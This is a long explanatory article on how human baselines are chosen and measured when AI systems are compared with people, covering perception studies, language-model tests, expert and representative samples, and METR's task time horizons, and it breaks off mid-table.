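The backwards clips matched the originals in length, loudness and pitch, so listeners couldn't use these features to tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, people scored 69.8% on trials where they played the clip only once. They had therefore understood something before the answer options could suggest what to listen for.

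The sums are the hardest test because one misheard word usually changes the answer. A listener who caught only "minus" could still beat chance by choosing the smaller number. Lepori and Firestone checked whether this explained the results by looking at the trials where that strategy would fail, and people scored 67.8% on those.

These scores are well above chance but fairly low. Assuming listeners either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 29% of the sums and 35% of the missing words. The 35% is probably too high for a typical phrase, because the researchers had picked the 20 phrases that earlier listeners most reliably identified as speech.

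The right baseline test depends on the claim. If a company claims that its program transcribes distorted speech better than people do, a human transcription score of 0% is relevant. Even then, these clips would be a poor choice, because the researchers kept the features that one program needed and removed others that people use. The forced-choice results refute the claim that people can't hear anything in the clips. Comparing a person's multiple-choice score with a program's transcription score would also be unfair, because having only two options makes the task easier for the program too.

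### Naming pictures that look meaningless

Image networks can confidently label patterns that seem to show nothing. AlexNet, for example, classified one round golden blob as a bagel. Firestone notes that AlexNet has no output for "looks a bit like a bagel but isn't one". It can only assign a label from its list, whereas a person can describe the picture as a blob.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 adversarial images and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess which label a neural network had chosen. Like the network, people had to choose from a fixed set of labels. When the options were the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

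That 88% is the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, by any margin. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for about 10% of the pictures. Someone guessing among 48 labels would match the network on one of the 48 pictures on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have agreed with the network. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on half of the pictures.

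Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments with ten of the pictures. The table combines their results with those of Zhou and Firestone.

| Labels to choose from | Agreement with the network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| The network's label and three random ones (ten pictures) | 49.8% | 25% |
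| The network's label and three that fit the picture's visible features (ten pictures) | 28.5% | 25% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| All 48 labels, with the question "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |

The last two rows differ only in the instructions, which had almost no effect. The answer options mattered much more. Choosing among all 1,000 of its labels, AlexNet was more than 99% confident that a picture with a bright orange curve was a "volcano". People given three random labels as alternatives might also choose "volcano", because nothing else on the list is orange. The colour no longer helped when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve an orange glow.

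The formula that divides answers into known and guessed doesn't work here, because it would imply that people knew the network's label for 48% of the pictures when they had two options but for 8% when they had 48 options. Many of them probably had partial information that ruled out some of the labels. A human score on any multiple-choice test depends on the wrong answers offered, so researchers should use the same options for the human baseline as for the machine's test and report how they chose them.

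The choice of pictures also affected the result. Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the most and least convincing of five pictures that the network had given the same label. On the least convincing ones, other people agreed with the network less often than they would have by guessing. The researchers also generated new pictures that resembled television static, and people agreed with the network on those no more often than chance.

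Zhou and Firestone found a real overlap between people and networks, since some of these pictures contain features that suggest the network's label to both. But the overlap is much smaller than the word "decipher" implies. It is also evidence only about similarity, because the pictures have no correct label against which to compare the accuracy of people and networks.

### Grammar and letter puzzles for language models

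The form of the question can also change a language model's score. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of whether models can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". One test asked the model which sentence was better and told it to reply with 1 or 2. The other compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences and counted the model as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. Models often did better on the second test.

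To answer the question, a model has to understand the instructions and connect its judgement to a number, as well as know the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf call such extra requirements "auxiliary task demands". Comparing probabilities removes them, so it is a better test of whether the model keeps track of grammar, but a worse test of whether it can help somebody who asks which of two sentences is correct, because that person sees only the answer.

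A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles that included this kind. Lewis and Mitchell then tried a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet began T, G, B, K, R, the same change would turn TGB into TGR. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

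Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly without a tool such as code execution. People also have to keep their place, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. On this view, the models may have identified the relation between the letters but miscounted.

Both explanations fit the drop in scores, but two tests could tell them apart. Researchers could ask a model which letter comes two places after B in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy to solve. They could also give it the analogy with every letter's position numbered. If the model fails at counting but solves the numbered puzzles, counting was the obstacle. If it counts correctly and still fails the puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation looks better. Counting should be less of an obstacle for current models, which can reason at length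 and run code, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about them.

Differences in instructions and practice can also distort the comparison. People in an experiment usually get an explanation, worked examples and practice trials, often with feedback, while a model may get only the question. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people and models must face similar demands for the comparison to be meaningful. Researchers can start by putting the participants' instructions and examples into the model's prompt. Feedback is harder to match, but they can show the model earlier questions with the correct answers marked.

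Giving the model and the people the same ten examples doesn't make them equally experienced, because the model may have trained on thousands of similar questions and the people may never have seen one. Testing the model and the people with and without the examples would show how much of the difference in their scores comes from unfamiliarity with the task.

### Is an adapted comparison arbitrary?

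Treating people and machines identically is a choice that can favour one of them. Ullman and colleagues gave both exactly the same crops, which produced the misleading difference. A serious objection to adapting the task to each side is that researchers could keep adapting it until they get the result they want.

Firestone's answer comes from research on how animals and people learn from rewards. Experimenters give rats water, children stickers and adults money. These different rewards serve the same purpose for each group, whereas giving everyone dollars would leave the rats with no reason to learn. Funke and colleagues did something similar when they took nearly the same search rule that Ullman's team had applied to people, applied it to a network, and let it lead to different crops.

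This doesn't justify every adaptation. Under Millière and Rathkopf's definition of an auxiliary demand, a demand can be removed only if it lowers the score and is separate from the ability that the claim is about. Replying with "1" or "2" is separate from knowing grammar, but it is less clear whether counting is separate from reasoning by analogy, which is why that dispute is hard to settle. Removing a demand that the system will also face in its intended work would make the test less useful for predicting its performance on that work.

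What researchers may change also depends on the kind of claim. Choosing separate crops for people and machines was reasonable because the question was whether recognition collapses suddenly, but in a comparison of accuracy it could give one side easier crops. For a superhuman claim, the test items and scoring should therefore stay the same, while the instructions, practice and answer format can be adapted.

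Researchers can guard against choosing a version of the task for the result it gives by fixing the design in advance. Lepori and Firestone registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and exclusion rules before they ran their experiments. It also helps to give the humans and the AI the same assistance, since improving conditions only for whichever scored worse tends to shrink the difference.

Adapting the task also doesn't remove every difference. Nim Chimpsky did not learn grammar even in sign language, and people given a network's own list of labels still chose different labels from the network for most of the meaningless pictures. When the result changes, as it did for the garbled speech, researchers should report the scores from both versions of the task so readers can see which one a claim depends on.

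## Choosing the people who stand for humanity

Most tests of language models do not compare the models with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced such tests at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and recorded whether each one presented a human baseline. The reviewers answered yes 146 times (32.4%) and no 305 times. There are six more answers than papers, which could change the percentage by only about one point.

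Disagreement among the reviewers matters more. When two of them coded the same paper, they agreed on this question about 80% of the time. If they misjudged papers with and without a baseline equally often, the true share would be closer to 27%.

A paper in the review would count as having a human baseline whether it tested three of the researchers' colleagues or a thousand strangers, so having a baseline doesn't mean it was a good one. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all of those papers had a human baseline, about half of the baselines would come from papers with no such statistics.

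Tests that only rank models against each other don't need human participants, but anyone who wants to call a model superhuman on one has to find a human comparison group first.

### Recruiting whoever is available

Researchers often begin with a convenience sample, a group they choose because it is easy to reach. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and models take "they" to mean one person or several, started with seven local students who had done well in linguistics. Because nearly all the available students had learned English as a second language, the researchers added native speakers from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. These were 41 self-described linguists and 25 non-linguists. Separate groups at least let readers see whether the human score depends on who took the test.

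The 480 participants in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) also came from Prolific, with 40 native speakers for each of 12 languages. The researchers replaced 39 people who left answers blank, failed attention checks or responded implausibly fast or slowly. Like SuperGLUE's screening of crowdworkers, this probably raised the baseline a little. The baseline represents attentive people who use a research website, and how much they differ from the rest of the population may vary by country.

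*PICon* (2026), which tests whether chatbots that play a character contradict themselves, recruited 63 people for its human baseline by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The researchers stopped recruiting once the average scores stabilized, which they checked by comparing everyone recruited so far with everyone recruited up to the previous wave. The last comparison was between all 63 people and 53 of the same people, so the ten newcomers would have had to differ from the rest by more than two standard deviations to be detected. Even a stable average would describe only the sort of people this chain of acquaintances reaches, and the researchers acknowledge that the method limits how representative their baseline is.

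Experts are harder to find. For *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (2026), researchers needed doctors and psychologists who assess disability claims. Local boards appoint these assessors for single sessions, so the researchers had no list to sample from at random. They sent invitations through the boards and offered money, and 35 people volunteered. Volunteers may be more confident or more interested in AI than other assessors, and without a list nobody can check whether they are.

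Some researchers borrow scores from earlier studies instead of recruiting people. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes nearly all of its human baselines from published work. It calculates 24 of 31 baselines directly from the original participants' data, which is better than copying an average out of a paper. But its pictures for the visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. If so, people would score above the baseline on the new pictures, and an agent that beats the baseline may still be worse than people. The planned fix is to test people on all ten tasks.

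### A representative sample of adults

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose choosing the human comparison group more deliberately. They want to compare AI systems with people on ten broad abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, but it usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.

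Their comparison group is a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a wide range of people, but they also want to predict how well a system will handle real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling and adult life. Participants would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system. The researchers would then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each ability.

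Such a sample would support a claim like "this system reasons better than 70% of adults who finished secondary school, on these tasks and with these tools". Few existing baselines can support that, because crowdworkers aren't typical of adults in general. The claim would still have to specify where the adults live, since a representative sample of Americans doesn't represent Indonesians. The sample would also exclude adults with less schooling, which probably raises the baseline.

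A random sample of adults can't support a claim about experts, even if it is large. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 is a trained virologist. A random sample of 1,000 adults would contain no virologists 90% of the time, and researchers would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one. A system at the 99th percentile of adults for virology might know less than every virologist, because the top 1% of adults is a hundred times larger than the whole profession. "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) largely avoids this problem by comparing systems only with adults who have the relevant skill.

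Burnell and colleagues warn that even a very representative sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability, so a score at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is. As a rough rule, if a system beats all n people in a random sample, up to about 3/n of the population could still be better than it, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 1,000, that is 0.3%, or 150,000 people in a population of 50 million adults.

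The percentiles for the ten abilities are also easy to misread when combined. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample, but it may be a different half for each ability. If the abilities were unrelated and the system only just passed every median, it would outscore fewer than one person in a thousand on all ten. At the 99th percentile on every ability, it would outscore at least 90% of people on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real figures would be closer to 50% and 99%. Researchers would have everyone's scores, so they could count how many people the system outscores on all ten.

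Giving people and systems the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it can change what the test measures. If both can use a search engine, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues think tool access should be decided separately for each test.

Others have chosen a "well-educated adult" as the standard for AGI and adapted human intelligence tests to machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standard human test may not measure the same thing in a machine. For example, recalling a long list of digits strains a person's memory but may be trivial for software that can still access the whole list. A large, representative sample makes the human score more reliable but doesn't solve this problem.

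The DeepMind proposal is a plan, which the team illustrates with three invented systems. Many of the tests don't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google announced a contest for outsiders to design tests for five of the ten abilities.

### Estimating how the whole world would do

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want a reference group that is wider still and includes everyone alive. They criticise AI researchers for comparing models with graduate students, collaborators and crowdworkers and then calling the result "human level". Since nobody can test a random sample of humanity, they use a five-step method in which language models estimate how such a sample would perform.

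1. **Collect questions that people have already answered.** They come from five sources, including the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, the TIMSS tests of younger pupils in mathematics and science, and a reasoning test that more than 168,000 British adults aged 40 to 69 took. The researchers use only questions that make sense without a picture.
2. **Rate what each question demands.** A language model rates it from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science.
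3. **Estimate the world's success rate.** Another prompt gives a model the question, its answer, a description of the people who took it and the share who got it right. The model then estimates what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. In one example, 19% of the PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps.
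4. **Turn that share into a difficulty level.** If p is the share of people who would succeed, the level is −log_B(p), where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.
5. **Check the estimates.** The researchers give a model the results of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and ask it to estimate the success rate of everybody who took the test. They already know that rate, so they can measure the error.

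The scales used an assumed base of 10 for every ability, so that each level would be ten times rarer than the one below, but the best-fitting base is estimated at about 32 for volume (how long a task takes a competent person), 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. If these estimates are right, level 4 is far rarer for volume than for spatial reasoning, and a model at level 4 in spatial reasoning is less impressive than it would be if the base were 10.

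These bases are rough because each comes from a straight line fitted to the average difficulty at no more than five levels. For social cognition, the line slopes the wrong way, as if people found the more demanding questions easier. The researchers attribute this to having too few questions at the higher levels.

Such a scale would be useful because it could put very different tests in the same units. It assumes that language models rate the questions sensibly and have enough information about humanity to adjust the success rates. The researchers checked the second assumption. The table compares five language models with the simplest estimate, which assumes that everybody does as well as the subgroup. ICAR is a set of public reasoning tests taken mostly by students, about three quarters of them in the United States.

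| Test and method | Average error | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, five language models | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| ICAR, subgroup's rate unchanged | 6.8 points | 0.95 |
| TIMSS, five language models | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| TIMSS, subgroup's rate unchanged | 12.9 points | 0.83 |

On ICAR, all five models had a smaller average error than the unchanged rate. On TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, three of the five did worse than the unchanged rate, and the other two did better by less than a point. All five had lower correlations than the unchanged rates, but this comparison is only approximate because the researchers averaged the two kinds of correlation differently.

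The models' estimates were least accurate for the countries where the method most depends on them. In one group of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true rates. In another, which included Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco, South Korea and Finland, the correlation was about 0.02, no better than chance. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to cultural distance in a predictable way. Even so, an estimate for the whole world must include the countries where the models are least accurate.

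Estimating the whole world from one sample is also harder than anything in the check, where the subgroup belonged to the group the model had to estimate and everybody had taken the same test. For the real estimate, a model has to extrapolate from 15-year-olds at school to pensioners, toddlers and adults who never went to school. Nobody knows the true answer, but the models' disagreement gives some idea of the uncertainty. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, and the other four models' estimates by 43 to 45 points, so DeepSeek must have differed from each of the others by at least 34 points on average. A scale that varies this much between models can't yet settle whether a system is superhuman. Newer models may do better, and the same checks could test that.

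"Everyone alive" is also a strange standard for ability. Romero and colleagues note that it includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier for an AI to reach. They reply that the world population only fixes the units, as an agreed length fixes the metre. Researchers could then place engineers, schoolchildren or an AI on the same scale. This answer is reasonable, but researchers would still have to test engineers to place them on the scale.

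*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a more modest scale, also with 18 abilities and levels from 0 to 5. Its designers had in mind that most adults could manage level 1 and only a small minority level 5, but they do not claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population. The scale can still show which abilities a job needs, but not how many people a system outperforms.

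### Experts for chemistry and biology

A representative sample would be nearly useless for some tests. Most adults could only guess why a virus culture had failed, so a model could beat 99% of them without being much help in a laboratory. When companies test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, they usually want to know whether it performs like an expert.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should report about such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each requirement has a minimum version and a fuller one. For a human baseline, they are:

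| | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their results | A summary score | Its uncertainty, why the researchers chose that summary, and any differences from the model's test |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | How the researchers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

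The company has to put all of this in its own report, even if somebody else ran the human test. If it calls the participants "experts", it must name their field and give their education or relevant experience, because a botany professor is an expert in biology but not in growing viruses.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented baseline of 15 experts with doctorates, who have eight hours and earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. They average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model's score of 70% falls inside that interval, so it doesn't establish that the model is better than the average expert. Readers would also learn that 13 of the 15 experts work in the United States.

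A company with no human baseline has to explain why. Recruiting people might be illegal or too expensive, or earlier models might already have far outperformed experts. The company must also offer another way to interpret the score, such as a threshold set by a panel of specialists. This is sensible, but such a threshold can show only that a model has reached a level that worries the panel, not that it is better than the panel's members.

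STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A company could test three tired experts with no internet access, describe this faithfully and get full credit for its baseline. Readers would at least know how little the comparison was worth. Poorly motivated experts make a model look more capable than it is, which helps the company in an advertisement but overstates the danger in a safety report.

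*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the standard to check reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader needs both human scores and confidence intervals to judge whether a model beat the experts. On a test of practical virology, OpenAI and Anthropic left out labelled confidence intervals, and Google left out the human scores.

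*SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments, gives a fuller description of its human baseline. About 74% of the group had doctorates, and the researchers gave each person questions from their own area. People and models both answered the questions once without background information and once with it. But the published percentages fit a group of 39 people, so each narrow specialty probably had only a few.

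In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI for biological risks, put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" of human experts on four biology tests. On the virology test, the model scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken it. How much we can conclude about virologists in general depends on how many experts took the test. By the same rule as before, if a model beats all 30 experts in a sample, up to about 10% of similar experts could still be better.

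Many of SecureBio's experts answered only some of the questions. On its test of very rare knowledge, the model outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions in their own field. Two questions are too few to show whether this person or the model is better, since someone who knows half of such answers would get both right a quarter of the time. A paired comparison would help by scoring the model and each expert on only the questions that expert answered. That would also avoid comparing a specialist's score on familiar questions with the model's average over the whole test.

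Comparing a system with a representative sample of adults shows how unusual its ability would be among them, while comparing it with experts shows whether it can match the people who would otherwise do the work. Researchers who want to make both claims need to recruit both groups.

### Testing people together with AI

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to testing AI against people at all. They argue that developers build what tests reward, so these tests encourage AI that replaces people. They say the tests also overlook skills that matter in a good partner, such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. An earlier experiment they cite found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team of person and AI less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. They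 would rather measure how much more people can achieve with an AI than without one.

This is a better question for an employer who plans to give staff an AI assistant. Neither a model's score alone nor a ranking of the model against people can answer it. For example, people recognised some distorted pictures that the more accurate network, Noisy Student, did not. If people and the network had worked together well, they might have identified some of those pictures correctly.

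But answering the question requires a human baseline, because "how much more" means more than people achieve alone. In the first study that Kulveit and colleagues propose, for example, programmers would fix real software problems while working with an AI in two different ways, and the researchers would compare them with programmers working alone and with the AI working alone.

Both solo groups are necessary. Suppose that programmers alone fix 50% of the problems, the AI alone fixes 80% and the two together fix 75%. The team scores 25 points higher than the programmers alone but 5 points lower than the AI alone. Researchers need the programmers' solo score to measure how much the AI helped them, and the AI's solo score to see that adding a person lowered the result.

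Kulveit and colleagues would still test AI on its own as a cheap first check. They would then use AI to simulate people, and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real ones, and would use them only for early screening. The whole-world estimates of Romero and colleagues deserve similar caution.

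Testing teams of people and AI makes recruitment harder, because people differ in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this a particularly important complication and want researchers to measure these differences first. Programmers who use AI every day could make an assistant look excellent, while equally good programmers who had never used one might gain little. Researchers would therefore have to report participants' experience with AI as well as their skill at the job, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI.

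## Timing professionals on software and research tasks

A person can name the objects in hundreds of photographs in an afternoon, but a single software task may take a professional all day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has built one of the best-known human baselines for work of this length. It measures the difficulty of each task mainly by how long people take, rather than by their scores.

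### Who METR timed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them from three collections. HCAST has tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, such as working out from examples how to convert data files to another format (56 minutes). RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems of eight hours each. The third has 66 steps that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

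METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, but METR (2026) noted in January that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. METR's own employees did the very short tasks.

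On HCAST tasks, the contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents (models with software that lets them run commands). They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools.

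The study draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of them (51%) succeeded. An appendix lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors put the cost of timing people at over $150,000, or about $60 an hour if all of it went to these attempts.

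### From human times to a time horizon

METR usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One very slow person affects this mean less than they would affect an ordinary average. Using ordinary averages would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

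p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes on the task, and β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is 50% when t equals h. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. This figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 worked. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people, and more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost.

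A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to fail half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The horizon uses human time as a unit of difficulty, and that time is based only on people who completed the task successfully. It therefore doesn't show that the model outperforms people on two-hour tasks. A superhuman claim would also require evidence of how often people succeed.

The curve assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and found that human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI on tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. One possible reason for the weak link between human time and difficulty is the time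 people need to get started. METR watched 50 recordings and found that people spent between 25% and 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Counting only successful attempts

Suppose five engineers try the same task. Three finish it, in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 4 and 8 hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is the cube root of 8, or 2 hours.

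But the two who gave up would have needed more than 4 and 8 hours. Even if both had been about to finish, the geometric mean for all five would be the fifth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 8, or about 3 hours. Counting only successes makes people look faster than they are. It also makes a model that completes the task look less capable, because the task is rated at 2 hours when it typically takes people at least 3.

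Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be greatest on long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. They left out the failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions, or a lack of the right expertise. The bonuses also gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a better-paying task.

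Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, would recover some of the lost information. It treats a failed 20-minute attempt as evidence only that the person needed more than 20 minutes. The method would still underestimate task lengths if people tended to give up when they were furthest from finishing.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time, about seven months in the 2025 study, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Changing every task's length by the same percentage moves all the models' horizons together, so it hardly affects the growth rate. A comparison with people depends on the horizons themselves, which are much less certain than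 their growth rate.

METR also calculated a time horizon for its contractors, including their failures, and got about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low, and they warn against comparing it directly with a model's. Such a comparison could lead someone to call o3 superhuman, since its time horizon is 110 minutes.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect human success rates are a better standard than a fixed 50%. That is right in principle, because a model that completes half of the eight-hour tasks may already match people who complete fewer than half. But people who had a financial reason to give up are a weak baseline. A better test would be to pay people enough to keep going, then compare their success rate with the model's.

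### Experts who know the code

METR also compared its contractors with the staff who maintain one of its own software projects, using several real problems from that project. It has times from both groups for four of the problems.

| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error caused by a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
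| Complete one part of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

A score of 1.0 means the maintainers could use the solution as it was, and 0.25 means it needed changes first. The contractors took between about 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the contractor with the smallest ratio hadn't fully solved the problem. The gap was large on all four problems, but they came from one project, so they can't show how large it would be elsewhere.

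The contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. The comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all failed to complete that task in about 30 attempts. The contractors struggled because they didn't know some of the project's tools and techniques. The models had knowledge of the tools but handled the larger context of the code poorly.

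Both groups were experts, so "performs like an expert" could mean finishing the comments in 93 minutes or in 5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that explains the current method, compares the people whose times it uses to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A firm choosing between a freelancer and an AI can use that baseline, but one that wants to replace the engineers who maintain its code needs those engineers' times.

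Familiarity also affects how well people judge the results. When several maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. A baseline that relies on human graders should therefore also report how well those graders know the work.

### Tasks that take days

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, which are the most expensive to time. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

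A researcher usually makes the estimate, and may consult an expert or look at how long similar tasks took. Times from staff who try out tasks to check that they work can also help. METR's earlier work on other subjects, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), marked whether people had attempted every task in a benchmark, only a sample, or none. Readers of any baseline need this information, because an estimated time can look just like a measured one.

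Estimates can be badly wrong even for short tasks. SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark, had annotators estimate how long each problem would take. METR's contractors tried four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer with a few hours' experience with the code, so the contractors' unfamiliarity with it probably explains part of the difference.

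In March, METR (2026) measured the noise in human timings and estimates of task length. About 80% of single human timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. If METR estimates that a task takes 16 hours, there is about an 80% chance that the true length is between 4 and 64 hours. Four successful timings instead of one would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6, but would require paying for four successful attempts at a task that may take days.

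Noise also tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because many of the longest measured times are too high by chance. METR suggests that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Counting only successes has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

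The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain the results become. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval doesn't include the error in the human times. The estimate falls to about 7 hours if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, and to 9 hours if it counts every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Better results on these short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

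Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended work. Models did worse than people on one new task, scoring philosophical arguments.

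*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from how well models perform, so that each new benchmark doesn't need its own human study. This could help sort tasks roughly by length, but a baseline calculated from models' results can't be independent evidence that models outperform people. The method may also work poorly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time and difficulty for AI are only weakly related.

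### People who work with an AI assistant

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) let people use AI in its human baseline. The benchmark has seven tasks in which a model builds an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices or answers bank customers' questions. A language model plays a business user who gives a broad description and reveals the details only when asked.

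Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours per task and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone in AppSci-Agent, the team's own software.

| What the agent had to do | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 99%, 99% | 72% |
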